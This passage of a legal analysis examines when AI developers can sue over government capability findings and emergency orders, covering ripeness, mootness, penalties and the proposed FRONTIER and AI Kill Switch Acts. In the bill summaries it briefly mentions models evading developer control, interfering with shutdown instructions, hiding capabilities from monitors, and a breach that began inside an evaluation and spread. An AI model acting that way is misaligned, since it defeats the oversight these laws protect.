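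Two Supreme Court rulings from 2026 point to different answers. In one, *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport*, decided in April, New Jersey had subpoenaed a nonprofit for information about its donors, and no court had yet enforced the subpoena. The justices unanimously held that issuing the subpoena was itself an injury, because it would deter donors and so burden the group's freedom of association (Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues, *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*, 2026). The Court wrote that a party "need not always wait for the government to take coercive action" (opinion reproduced in Spill, *Unanimous Supreme Court Affirms Standing to Challenge Subpoena*). It also found the case ripe, rejecting the state's comparison with property cases, in which an owner must first obtain a final decision from the authorities (Inverse Condemnation, *SCOTUS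 Gives Takings Ripeness Hints in First Amendment Opinion*, 2026).

A developer could cite *First Choice* against the argument that it has suffered no injury until it is penalized. Comparing its customers to the nonprofit's donors would be a weaker argument, because the injury in *First Choice* was to a constitutional right.

The government would prefer the other ruling, which concerned an executive order on elections. The order directed agencies to propose rules and to prioritise certain prosecutions, and several states sued. The President asked the Supreme Court to suspend an injunction against the order, according to law.co (2026). The majority held that the states lacked standing to challenge the provisions on postal rules, because any injury would come from action an official "might take in the future", CyberScoop reports. It also said that the instruction to prosecutors "does nothing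 to" the states. A developer that objects to a covered frontier model designation because Commerce might later restrict exports would face almost the same answer.

None of these rulings abolishes discretionary ripeness, so *National Park Hospitality* still binds lower courts. A developer should argue that an injury sufficient for standing also makes the dispute ripe, and then show fitness and hardship as well. Even if discretionary ripeness disappeared, a developer suing under the APA over harm from publicity alone would probably fail *Bennett*'s second condition. The change would matter more for a constitutional claim, which may not need final agency action.

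### Withdrawn findings and new models

A dispute that was ripe when the developer sued can become moot before judgment. The Congressional Research Service explains that a live controversy must exist through all stages of a case. An agency cannot automatically end a lawsuit by stopping the challenged conduct, since it could start again once the judge dismissed the case. The court must be satisfied that the conduct will not recur, although some appeals courts trust the government's assurances more than a private party's.

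The agency's explanation for withdrawing a finding therefore matters a good deal. If the agency admits that the test was faulty and stops using it, the case is probably over. If it withdraws the finding but defends the method, the developer can cite *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), in which the Supreme Court refused to treat a dispute over power-plant rules as moot because the government still defended its approach and had not said it would abandon that approach. If the agency gives no explanation, as when it ended the restrictions behind the *Legion* lawsuit, both sides can argue over whether the case is moot.

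An agency may also replace the finding. In 2001 the D.C. Circuit dismissed a challenge to mining rules as moot because new rules had replaced them. If that happens, the developer should amend its complaint to challenge the new finding, as Hesai did when the Defense Department relisted the company.

The developer may also replace the model while the case continues. The finding still matters if the developer sells the older model or customers run it. Once the model is retired, setting the finding aside may change nothing. Even then, the case could proceed if the developer still faced a fine for releasing the older model, or if the agency automatically treated successor models as covered.

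Otherwise the developer would need the exception for disputes that are likely to recur but end too quickly for a court to decide them. The Supreme Court applied it in *Kingdomware Technologies v. United States* (2016), a case about government contracts that the winning bidders had already completed. The Court considered two years too short for full judicial review, and Kingdomware regularly bid for similar work. Frontier models often last less than two years, so the developer should have little trouble showing that its dispute would end too quickly.

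The second half is harder, because the developer must show a reasonable expectation that the agency will treat it the same way again. If the agency had rewritten its cyber tests in the meantime, a judge could fairly conclude that a ruling on the old ones would help nobody. The government might also argue that the developer ended the dispute by choosing to retire the model. A developer that plans to replace a model during the lawsuit should tell the court early and explain which of the disputed tests the agency will use on the replacement.

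## Choosing between suing at once and waiting for a penalty

Even when a finding is final and the dispute is ripe, section 704 of the APA lets a court review the finding only if the developer has "no other adequate remedy in a court". The government can therefore argue that the developer should wait and contest the finding in court if officials ever seek a penalty. *Sackett* and *Hawkes* largely defeat this argument when waiting is dangerous for the developer, but the argument is stronger when waiting carries little risk.

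### Why waiting was not adequate in Sackett and Hawkes

Landowners in the Sacketts' position ordinarily got to court when the EPA sued them. The Supreme Court found this inadequate because the Sacketts could not start that case themselves, and their potential penalties grew each day they waited for the EPA to sue. They could also have applied to the Army Corps of Engineers for a permit and challenged a refusal in court. The Court found this inadequate too, because being able to challenge one agency's refusal is not ordinarily an adequate remedy for action another agency has already taken.

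The government hardly defended these alternatives. It argued instead that Congress had meant to rule out early review, because the Clean Water Act provides for prompt review of penalties that the EPA imposes after a hearing but does not mention review of compliance orders. The Court replied that if one such provision in a long statute could exclude all other review, the APA's presumption in favour of review "would not be much of a presumption at all". So if an AI statute let developers appeal fines but did not mention findings, that omission would probably not bar a developer from challenging a finding.

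In *Hawkes* the same agency issued the determination and decided on permits, so the Court needed a different reason to hold that the companies did not have to apply for a permit before suing. It relied on the expense of applying, and on the fact that the permit process would not reopen the finding that the Act covered the land. The Corps wanted a groundwater study, a vegetation survey and inventories of similar wetlands nearby, which might have affected only whether the companies got a permit.

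The Court held that a party does not have to wait to be sued when it risks "serious criminal and civil penalties". Syfert lists a 2019 ruling in which a federal trial court in New Hampshire quoted that passage in the state lottery commission's suit against the Attorney General.

### When a developer's alternatives might be better

A licensing process could be an adequate remedy if it gave the developer a real second chance on the disputed point. If a statute required the agency to retest the model, decide on a licence within 30 days, and defend a refusal in court, a judge might well tell the developer to apply for a licence. A hearing inside the agency would not be enough by itself, because section 704 refers to a remedy in a court.

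Waiting for a penalty case could also be adequate if the developer lost nothing in the meantime. The government's best recent support for that argument is *Federal Communications Commission v. AT&T, Inc.* (2026), in which the U.S. Supreme Court considered penalties of about $57 million against AT&T and $47 million against Verizon for failing to protect customers' location data. A company that received such an order could ask an appeals court to review it on the agency's record, or it could do nothing. The Justice Department then had five years to sue for the money and would have to prove the whole case to a jury. Meanwhile, no interest built up, and the Commission could not hold the unpaid order against the company.

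The carriers paid, went to the appeals courts, and argued that they had been denied a jury. Eight justices disagreed, because the carriers could have had a jury by waiting to be sued. The case concerned the constitutional right to a jury trial, not section 704, and Congress had provided for early review anyway. But government lawyers could apply the same reasoning to any law under which a company can safely ignore an order until someone sues.

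The carriers' case would be a poor guide to most AI disputes, because the carriers had stopped the programmes at issue in 2019 and were not adding new violations while they decided what to do. A developer that keeps selling a model after an adverse finding may commit a new violation every day, even if no one can enforce the finding itself. The peat companies faced the same risk, since the penalties they feared were for breaking the Clean Water Act, not for ignoring the determination.

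### Three courses after a binding finding

Under the second version of the hypothetical finding, the developer must file safety documents within 30 days and hold back the release, or face penalties of $1 million a day. It can comply and sue, defy the finding and defend itself later, or comply and wait.

A developer that complies and sues must pay legal fees and loses sales that it cannot recover. Because the judge will normally look only at the agency's record, the developer's own test results will help most if it gave them to the evaluators beforehand. The judge may dismiss the suit early because the finding is tentative or the dispute is unripe. The developer would then have wasted months, but it could still raise the technical question later because the court would not have decided it.

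Losing on the merits is worse. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corp.* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court noted that a party that sues early and loses may be unable to argue the same question again when someone enforces the agency's decision. If the loss is in an appeals court, it may also hurt other developers, because trial judges in that court's region have to follow its ruling.

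A developer that defies the finding releases the model, keeps the sales, and challenges the finding when the government sues. The court's record is hard to predict. Under a statute like the one in the AT&T case, the court would decide the facts anew, and the government would have to prove what the model can do through witnesses whom the developer could cross-examine. Under another statute, the judge might only review the finding on the agency's record, with the usual deference. The developer cannot raise this defence at all if Congress has barred challenges to the finding in enforcement suits.

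A developer that waits for a penalty also loses control of the timetable. Justice Alito complained in *Sackett* that the EPA "may wait as long as it wants before deciding to sue" while the fines mount. An agency in a hurry can instead ask a judge within days to block the release, which would end the sales that made defiance attractive.

A developer that complies and waits saves legal fees, stays on good terms with the agency, and can see whether officials retest the model or another company sues first. But it loses the same sales as a developer that complies and sues. Waiting probably won't improve its record either, since a judge who hears the case three years later will still look mainly at what the agency knew on the day of the finding.

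The government has no reason to penalise a developer that obeys, so a developer that complies and waits will never face an enforcement case in which it might defend itself. Unless it sues in time, no judge will examine the finding. Complying and waiting makes most sense for a developer that expects to replace the model within weeks, or that has a firm date for a retest before its deadline to sue.

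In the same investigation, the Commission also assessed penalties of roughly $80 million against T-Mobile and $12 million against Sprint. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T*, the carriers chose to pay and appeal rather than wait for a suit that might never have come. Waiting would not have increased their penalties, so their choice suggests that large companies prefer to appeal right away.

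### What defiance costs at $1 million a day

A developer that defies a valid finding for 200 days owes up to $200 million. Whether that is more than it would lose by holding back the release depends on how much the model would earn and how likely the developer is to lose in court.

Let *R* be the net revenue that the developer gives up for each day it holds the release, *P* the daily penalty, and *q* the chance that a court upholds the finding. Suppose the court rules after *T* days. Holding the release costs *R* × *T*. Defying the finding costs, on average, *q* × *P* × *T*. The number of days cancels out, so defiance is cheaper when

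*R* > *q* × *P*

With *P* at $1 million and *T* at 200 days, the figures are:

| Chance of losing | Average penalty over 200 days | Daily net revenue above which defiance is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20 million | $100,000 |
| 40% | $80 million | $400,000 |
| 70% | $140 million | $700,000 |
| 100% | $200 million | $1 million |

As the last row shows, a developer certain of losing in court could still profit from defying the finding. If its model would earn $3 million a day, it could make $400 million more by doing so for 200 days. Congress could raise the penalty. The proposed FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) gives a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day for breaking such an order. At that maximum,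 a single continuing violation would cost $2 billion over 200 days, and every figure in the table would be ten times as high.

The formula leaves out criminal liability, which would decide the matter for most executives because a company can budget for a fine but not for its chief executive's imprisonment. The same summary describes wilful violations of the bill's emergency orders as criminal, and PolicyRisk's summary puts the maximum penalty at a $1 million fine and ten years in prison. A developer that has received a signed finding would struggle to claim that its violation was accidental.

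The formula also uses only the average penalty. With a 10% chance of losing, that average is $20 million, but the developer would pay either nothing or up to $200 million, and a start-up might not survive the larger penalty. A judge might impose less than the maximum, or count several violations a day. If the law also let the court take the revenue from the unlawful release, the break-even point would rise to *q* × *P* / (1 − *q*). At a 40% chance of losing, the model would then have to earn about $667,000 a day to break even, instead of $400,000.

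Some omissions point the other way, such as the chance that the government never sues. On the other side of the comparison, *R* should include only sales that the developer loses for good, because some customers will buy the model later. But if competitors overtake the product within months, most sales missed during a 200-day delay are probably permanently lost.

The largest omission may be the harm the model does. A finding that a court would uphold is more likely to be correct, so the developer is most likely to be penalized when its model is most dangerous. If someone uses the model in a serious cyberattack during those 200 days, the developer could face damages claims far larger than the penalty.

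A government lawyer might argue that $1 million a day is so small for a large developer that waiting for a penalty is an adequate alternative to suing at once. This argument has little support in *Hawkes*, where the Court did not compare the penalties with the peat companies' income. It would also fail if the statute had criminal penalties.

### Filing suit does not suspend the duty

The developer's duties continue after it sues. If it releases the model while the case is pending, it incurs penalties at the same rate as a developer that never sued.

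To stop this, the developer must ask for a temporary order. Under section 705 of the APA, an agency can postpone its own action while a lawsuit is pending, and a court can do so to prevent irreparable injury. Judges mainly consider whether the challenger is likely to win, what harm it would suffer in the meantime, and where the public interest lies. Xiaomi got such an order, but Anthropic did not get one from the D.C. Circuit. A developer whose model has just scored above a cyberattack threshold should expect the government to rely mainly on security in its reply.

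Congress can also write the rule into a statute. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), a bill, would make an emergency order take effect as soon as the developer receives it. Filing suit would not suspend the order unless the court ordered it. The court would have ten days to set a schedule, not to decide the case.

In the invented example, the developer should ask for a temporary order immediately, because the 30-day filing deadline will probably arrive before a final ruling. It should also ask the judge to state that no penalties will build up while the order lasts. In *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), Justices Stevens and Marshall disagreed about whether a temporary injunction protects a company that later loses, and the Court did not settle the question.

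### Deadlines for an early suit

Many special review statutes set short deadlines. The Hobbs Act, which covers certain orders of the Federal Communications Commission, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and several other agencies, allows 60 days, and the Clean Air Act generally allows the same. The federal hazardous waste cleanup law allows 90 days, and the Clean Water Act allows 120 for the actions it lists. The government often has far longer. In the AT&T case, it had five years to sue for the penalties, while the carriers had 60 days to seek early review.

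If no special deadline applies, the developer has six years to sue from the date when "the right of action first accrues", a statutory phrase quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Corner Post and the Statute of Limitations for Administrative Procedure Act Claims* (2024). Many appeals courts had long counted from the day the agency finished its action. In *Corner Post, Inc. v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2024), a North Dakota truck stop challenged a Federal Reserve rule on debit-card fees issued in 2011, before the truck stop existed. The Supreme Court let the suit proceed because the six years begin only when the agency's action injures the party suing.

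*Corner Post* would give little help to a developer named in a threshold finding. The finding injures the developer as soon as it has to hold back a release, so the six-year period for suing starts at about the date of the finding, whether it is counted from the agency's action or from the injury. The ruling matters more for challenges to the threshold itself. If an agency published a binding threshold in 2027, a company founded in 2032 could still challenge it after its first model exceeded the threshold. Deadlines set by particular statutes may be less flexible. The Congressional Research Service points out that each depends on its own wording, and that some run from a specific event instead of from the injury.

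In practice, six years is too long to wait, because the developer will probably have retired the model well before then and the case may be moot. Delay also weakens a request for a temporary order, because a judge will ask why a company claiming irreparable harm waited eight months to sue.

### Whether a silent developer keeps its defence

If the government later seeks a penalty, a developer that missed the deadline for an early suit may still want to argue that the finding was wrong. The harshest precedent is *Yakus v. United States* (1944), in which Massachusetts meat dealers faced criminal charges for selling beef above the maximum price. The Emergency Price Control Act had given them 60 days to protest to the Price Administrator, whose decision they could appeal to a special court. They had not protested, and the Supreme Court held that the judge at their criminal trial could not consider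 whether the price regulation was valid.

For decades it was unclear how far this rule extended beyond wartime. In *PDR Network v. Carlton & Harris Chiropractic* (2019), the Supreme Court considered whether the Hobbs Act bound trial judges to the Federal Communications Commission's reading of the law on junk faxes, but did not decide the question.

The U.S. Supreme Court answered that question six years later in *McLaughlin*. A chiropractic practice had sued the healthcare company McKesson on behalf of itself and other recipients of unsolicited faxes. While the case was pending, the Commission ruled that the law did not cover faxes received through online services. The trial judge treated the ruling as binding and ended the group claim, which left the practice with $6,000 for twelve faxes. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the judge should have interpreted the law independently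 while giving the agency's view appropriate respect. It applied the same rule to private lawsuits and to penalty cases brought by the government.

Justice Kavanaugh's majority opinion sorts statutes that provide for early review into three groups:

- Some expressly bar a later challenge. The Clean Water Act, the Clean Air Act and the hazardous-waste law do this for the actions they cover.
- Some expressly allow or contemplate a later challenge, such as the Toxic Substances Control Act.
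- Some are silent, such as the Hobbs Act. Under these, a defendant can normally still dispute the agency's reading of the statute.

The Court distinguished *Yakus* because the wartime law both gave a special court exclusive power to determine whether a regulation was valid and barred all other courts from even considering the question. The Hobbs Act has something like the first provision but not the second. A developer's lawyers should therefore check any AI statute for a similar bar on other courts. The FRONTIER Act, for instance, would restrict later challenges to its emergency orders.

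A developer that received a finding about its own model should not rely too heavily on *McLaughlin*. The decision concerned what a statute meant, not whether an agency had its facts right. The Court noted that judges in enforcement cases may also consider whether an agency acted arbitrarily, but it did not need to explore the point. The decision therefore gives firmer support to an argument that a model falls outside the legal definition of a frontier model than to an argument that the evaluators used unsound tests.

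The majority's fairness arguments also apply poorly to such a developer. Kavanaugh worried about small businesses that had never heard of an agency's order, and companies that did not exist when the agency issued it. He suggested that barring their defences might violate due process. A developer that received the finding by letter, with 60 days to challenge it, has a much weaker complaint. The APA makes an exception where the law has provided a "prior, adequate, and exclusive opportunity for judicial review". If the finding followed a contested hearing, the government could also cite *Port of Boston* (1970), which the Court read as barring a party that loses before an agency from reopening the result in the wrong court.

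### How winning early review can hurt developers that waited

The arguments for early review can therefore harm developers that did not sue. Suppose an AI statute gives developers 60 days to challenge a final threshold finding and expressly bars them from disputing it later. One developer sues within a week and persuades the D.C. Circuit that the finding was final on the day the agency head signed it. A second developer received an identical letter eight months ago and has been discussing the test settings with officials since. Under the court's ruling, the second developer's deadline to sue passed six months ago.

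If the statute did not address later challenges, the second developer would probably keep at least its legal arguments under *McLaughlin*. But it could raise them only in an enforcement case, so it would have to disobey and wait for the government to seek a penalty. It could instead ask the agency for a new finding and sue if the agency refused. The Court in *McLaughlin* described a similar option, petitioning an agency for a new rule or ruling, as largely illusory, because agencies can decline and judges review those refusals deferentially.

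The government faces a milder version of the same difficulty. If its lawyers tell one court that threshold findings are only preliminary, they will have trouble arguing in another that a developer missed the deadline to challenge a finding. A developer should keep copies of such statements, but it would be rash to rely on them and let a deadline pass.

A developer that isn't ready to sue can ask the agency, well before the earliest deadline that could apply, to confirm in writing that the finding is preliminary and that no duties or penalties apply yet. If the agency agrees, the developer can probably release the model, and the period for suing has probably not started. If the agency refuses, the developer should count that period from the date of the original finding and prepare to file.

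## How Congress and agencies can set the date of review

Congress can set the timing of review in the statute that creates a finding. It did so for large financial firms, which have 30 days to sue after a designation. Within constitutional limits, it can also postpone review by declaring an early decision not final or by removing the courts' power to hear a challenge. The most detailed federal AI bill of 2026 would do both for the first weeks of an emergency order, then allow a developer to sue.

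### What the Secretary of Commerce would have to find

Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model. The Secretary must find that the activity "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve one of the following:

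- help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available;
- a cyberattack, or conduct such as theft or assault, that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight;
- the model evading the control of its developer or user.

"Imminent" means only "present or impending", which leaves the Secretary a good deal of room.

The Secretary would be deciding whether a model is dangerous, which is a different question from whether its abilities cross a threshold. A model could score far above a cyber threshold and still present no imminent risk because its developer keeps it on a secure server. But the score would be obvious evidence for an order. If the Secretary has published relevant methods, the bill requires a technical assessment using them before the finding, and the Secretary must attach the assessment to the written reasons. A judge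 would therefore see the capability test as part of the case for an order, but Section 8 does not create a separate right to challenge the test.

The process could also start with a private auditor. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". If the auditor determined that inadequate safeguards made a model pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The developer probably could not challenge the referral under the APA, because the auditor is not an agency and the Secretary could decline to act.

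### From a provisional order to a final one

Before making the full finding, the Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a "preliminary determination", which requires no technical assessment. The Secretary would normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this step by explaining in writing that the risk was too imminent to wait.

Under existing law, a developer could make a good argument that a provisional order was final, because it would impose an immediate duty. The bill rules out this argument by stating that such an order "shall not be deemed final agency action" under section 704 of the APA. It also denies every court jurisdiction to review, block or suspend the order until the Secretary issues a final one. The only stated exception is for certain constitutional claims.

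A developer could challenge a *final* order immediately, but only in the federal district court in Washington. It could not wait to raise its objections in a penalty case, because the order's validity "may not be reexamined" there. The government would bring the penalty case in the same court, so a developer that had already disobeyed the order could still file its own challenge. Section 8 sets no deadline for that challenge.

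One sentence on the standard of review could make it much harder for developers to have an order suspended while they challenge it. The court could set aside *or stay* (temporarily suspend) a final order only if it "determines that such order is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful. Judges ordinarily grant a stay when the challenger is *likely* to win. Read literally, this sentence would require the judge to decide the whole case before granting one.

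The table gives the latest dates if the developer waits until day 10 to ask for a hearing and the Secretary uses all the time available.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer receives the provisional order and must obey it |
| 10 | Last day to apply for an expedited hearing |
| 40 | The Secretary must have held the hearing and ruled |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
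| 55 | If the developer sued over a final order on day 45, the court must have set a schedule |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |
| 225 | The first renewal lapses unless the Secretary renews it again |

Each renewal can last up to 90 days and needs a new finding based on the facts at that time. The developer can challenge a renewal as it would a final order, so a case over an expired order need not start over. Replacing the model would not necessarily help the developer, because an order also covers modified versions and later models trained substantially on the restricted model's outputs, unless the Secretary provides otherwise.

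A developer can shorten this calendar by applying for a hearing on day 1. The Secretary must then rule by day 31, and the provisional order lapses seven days after the ruling. At the hearing, the developer can see all the information behind the order, and the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports it.

But asking for the hearing can delay access to court. If the developer does not apply, the Secretary can issue a final order once the ten days are over, and the developer can sue the day it is issued. If the developer applies, the Secretary has to rule on the application first. Skipping the hearing would still usually be a mistake, because the developer would give up its best chance to see the evidence and the Secretary would not have to issue the final order early.

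At the maximum penalty of $10 million a day, a developer that defied a provisional order for 45 days could owe $450 million for a single continuing violation. If it also defied the first final order for 90 days, the total could reach $1.35 billion. The government would probably not let defiance go on that long. On the first day, the Attorney General could ask the court for an injunction, and the court would have to grant it on proof that the developer had violated the order or was about to. The government ordinarily has to show irreparable harm to get an injunction, but it would not have to here.

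### Whether a provisional order can escape review

Suppose the Secretary suspends a model on 1 March, rejects the developer's case at a hearing, and lets the order lapse on 15 April. The developer has lost six weeks of sales, but on the most natural reading of the bill, no court could ever decide whether the Secretary had complied with the statute, because courts have no jurisdiction "before a final order has been issued" and the Secretary never issued one.

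If the Secretary issues a final order, the court can review the provisional order along with it. A Secretary with weak evidence would therefore have a reason to let the provisional order lapse. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office mentions court review of emergency orders but not the bar on challenging provisional ones.

A developer that disobeyed a provisional order could challenge this reading in a penalty case. The bill forbids courts to re-examine a final order in such a case but has no matching sentence about provisional orders, which suggests that the developer could argue that its order was invalid. The government would answer that no court has jurisdiction to "review" a provisional order, whoever raises the question. The developer could then cite *McLaughlin*. The law in *Yakus* expressly forbade courts even to consider whether price regulations were valid, and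 the FRONTIER Act has no such ban for provisional orders. This argument is respectable, but it would not help a developer that obeyed the order.

A developer that obeys an order might rely on another clause, which lets it sue and makes an action to restrict a model unenforceable unless officials take the action "in accordance with this section". It could argue that a provisional order issued without notice or the required written explanation did not comply with the section. But the bar on jurisdiction has only one stated exception, for constitutional claims, and a judge would probably apply the bar as the more specific rule.

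The developer could also claim that the Secretary had acted beyond any statutory power. The bill forbids a second provisional order against the same activity unless the facts are materially different, so a repeat order would violate the kind of "specific prohibition" the Supreme Court required for such a claim in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas*. The developer would still have to persuade a judge to hear the claim despite the express bar.

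The constitutional exception preserves claims that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. A developer could bring such a claim immediately, and apparently in a federal court outside Washington. The exception less clearly covers a complaint about one order, such as a claim that the Secretary suspended a model to punish its developer's political speech. Under *Webster v. Doe*, Congress must be clear if it means to bar constitutional claims, which helps the developer. The government could respond that Congress had listed the claims it meant to save.

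The reading is therefore sound for a developer that obeys and has only statutory objections, but doubtful for one that disobeys and faces a penalty.

### The due-process objection

A developer could argue that the Constitution bars the government from halting sales of a product for 45 days on untested evidence. Due process normally requires notice and some kind of hearing before the government takes property away. In emergencies, the Supreme Court has let officials act first, as long as a prompt hearing follows.

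How soon review must follow government action depends on the circumstances. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal officials immediately halt mining that endangered the public, partly because an operator could ask for temporary relief and officials had to respond within five days. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York officials had suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after his horse failed a drug test. The Court accepted that they could suspend him without a full hearing first. But state law set no date for the later hearing and allowed up to 30 days after it for a decision, so he could have served the whole suspension before anyone ruled. The Court held that this denied him due process.

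The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary decide on day 40 of a 45-day order, so *Barchi* is a good precedent for the developer. The government would prefer *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), in which the Court allowed up to 90 days between a suspended bank official's request for a hearing and the decision. But a grand jury had indicted that official, which gave some independent assurance that the suspension was justified. A referral from an independent auditor might provide that assurance for an AI order, but a preliminary determination by the Secretary alone would not.

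None of these cases entitles a developer to a *judge* within 45 days, since a fair and prompt hearing inside the agency may be enough. The case for a judge is stronger where disobeying an order is very expensive. In *General Electric v. Jackson* (2010), the D.C. Circuit upheld the EPA's power to issue clean-up orders that companies could not challenge in advance. A company could refuse to comply, and the EPA would then have to go to court before the company owed any penalty. If a developer could not dispute a provisional order in a penalty case, it would risk $450 million without that protection. A judge might let the developer dispute the order to avoid ruling on whether the statute was constitutional.

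### What the bill would have changed in June 2026

Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer facing a restriction imposed by other means could sue at once in Washington.

This clause could have given Anthropic a case against the Fable and Mythos letter, even though the export-control Act exempts such letters from APA review. The government would have replied that the letter rested on a different ground, the risk of use by foreign military intelligence. Because the clause applies if imminent catastrophic risk is a "substantial part" of the reason for an action, the judge would have had to examine Commerce's actual reasons.

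The clause also covers actions with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model. A developer might therefore use it to challenge informal pressure that does not meet *Bennett*'s second condition, such as a request to limit a launch to trusted partners. The developer would have to prove that officials were responding to an imminent catastrophic risk, and the officials could answer that they had only asked for a precaution.

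If Commerce had instead used a provisional order, Anthropic would have had a right to the evidence and a hearing. It still could not have obtained court review on statutory grounds, because the controls lasted only 18 days. Anthropic's customers would have been worse off than under present law, because only the developer can apply for a hearing and the bar on court review would also have applied to Legion LegalTech.

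### The bill's status

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of early September. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that a cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, had been pressing for a committee vote that month and for new language on containing models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by 17 September but none had reached the House floor.

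On 19 November Trahan released a revised summary that would leave more protective state laws in place. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that no revised text had followed. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and the sponsors would then have to reintroduce the bill, so its review provisions may well change. Senate negotiators have a separate draft that would let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

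### Three other federal proposals

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would give the Secretary of Homeland Security emergency powers to use after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Examples include a model interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding a capability from a monitoring system, or unintentionally causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. A high test score alone would not qualify, because the bill excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing".

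That exclusion could produce early lawsuits. Broadband Breakfast describes a breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill's introduction. The breach involved a model OpenAI had not released, and it began inside an OpenAI evaluation before spreading beyond it. A developer in that position could argue that the incident was not covered, and a court could decide much of the dispute by interpreting the statute.

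The developer would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The order would stay in force throughout. The developer could also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order, and the bill does not require it to seek reconsideration first. It could therefore file on the first day, whereas a developer under a provisional order in the FRONTIER Act would have to wait.

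The penalties are higher, up to $20 million for each day a developer defies an emergency order, though the Department would have to offer a hearing before imposing them. The bill does not address whether a developer that missed the 60-day deadline could still dispute the order in a penalty case. Under *McLaughlin*, the developer could normally still argue that the Department had misread the statute, because the bill does not say otherwise. The bill also does not provide for review of a determination that leads to no order. A developer that objected only to the determination would have to rely on the APA and *Bennett*.

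Lieu wants the bill passed before this Congress ends. It was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November.

The Great American AI Act, the June 2026 discussion draft from which the FRONTIER Act grew, would rely on private auditors. Bullock (2026) explains in *Congress Should Do Something* that these auditors would regularly assess whether a developer was doing enough about catastrophic risks, under rules written by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Center could penalise a developer for failing to hire an auditor or hand over records. But Bullock could not tell what would happen if the auditor found the safeguards inadequate, and thought the developer might not have to do anything meaningful in response.

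An adverse audit would be hard to challenge under the APA because a private body would have made the finding, and the finding might have no legal consequences. A fine from the Center would be much easier to challenge. The draft has no known provision on when courts could hear these disputes. The draft's transparency and auditing sections would expire after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

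The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025, comes closest to official capability testing. The Energy Department would test advanced models and give developers formal reports on the likelihood of events such as loss of control. A developer would have to take part in the programme to release a covered model, but would not need a good result. Violations would bring fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill does not appear to say when a developer could challenge a report in court, so under *Flue-Cured* a bad report would probably be unreviewable until another official imposed a duty based on it. A demand for the model's weights would more likely be reviewable, because the daily fine would back it.

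### How agencies can hasten or delay finality

An agency can do much to set the date of review without new legislation. If it wants early review, it can have its head sign the finding, give the finding an effective date, and issue a regulation describing such findings as final, as the Army Corps of Engineers did for its wetland determinations. It can also promise not to bring enforcement cases for a year against developers whose models fall below the threshold. If that promise binds the agency, a developer whose model is above the threshold can rely on *Hawkes* almost directly to seek review.

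An agency cannot avoid review just by calling its finding preliminary or stating that it has no legal effect, because courts judge finality by what the agency has done. Otherwise any agency could exempt itself from the APA with a disclaimer. In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), the D.C. Circuit reviewed EPA guidance on monitoring air pollution, even though the guidance included a statement that it was not final agency action, because EPA staff and state permit authorities were treating it as binding.

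A disclaimer of legal effect can still delay review if it is accurate. In *National Mining Association v. McCarthy* (2014), the same court refused to review EPA guidance on permits for coal mines because state authorities and applicants could ignore it without legal consequences. Officials who disclaim legal effect therefore have to treat the document as non-binding. If the Center for AI Standards and Innovation labelled a score "for information only" and Commerce then denied licences to every model that scored higher, a court would give the label little weight.

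A declaration by Congress has more force than one by an agency because it changes the law that the court has to apply. A judge could reject an agency's statement that a finding is not final, but would have to follow the same statement in the FRONTIER Act unless it was unconstitutional.

Splitting the decision into stages is a more reliable way to postpone review. An agency might send the developer a provisional score, take comments for 30 days, repeat the disputed tests and then sign a determination. The developer would probably have to wait for the signature before going to court, but it could correct mistakes before they did harm. The approach fails if officials impose restrictions at the first stage. It also becomes unfair if the later stages have no dates, so a developer should ask for a timetable before it submits a model.

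The agency could also make a binding promise not to use the finding in any licensing or penalty decision. The developer would then lose most of its grounds for suing, but would also have little left to fear. A promise made only after the developer has sued carries less weight, as the government found in *Abbott Laboratories*. The developer should also check whom the promise binds, because a promise from the Center might not stop export-control officials elsewhere in Commerce, let alone another department, from using the finding.

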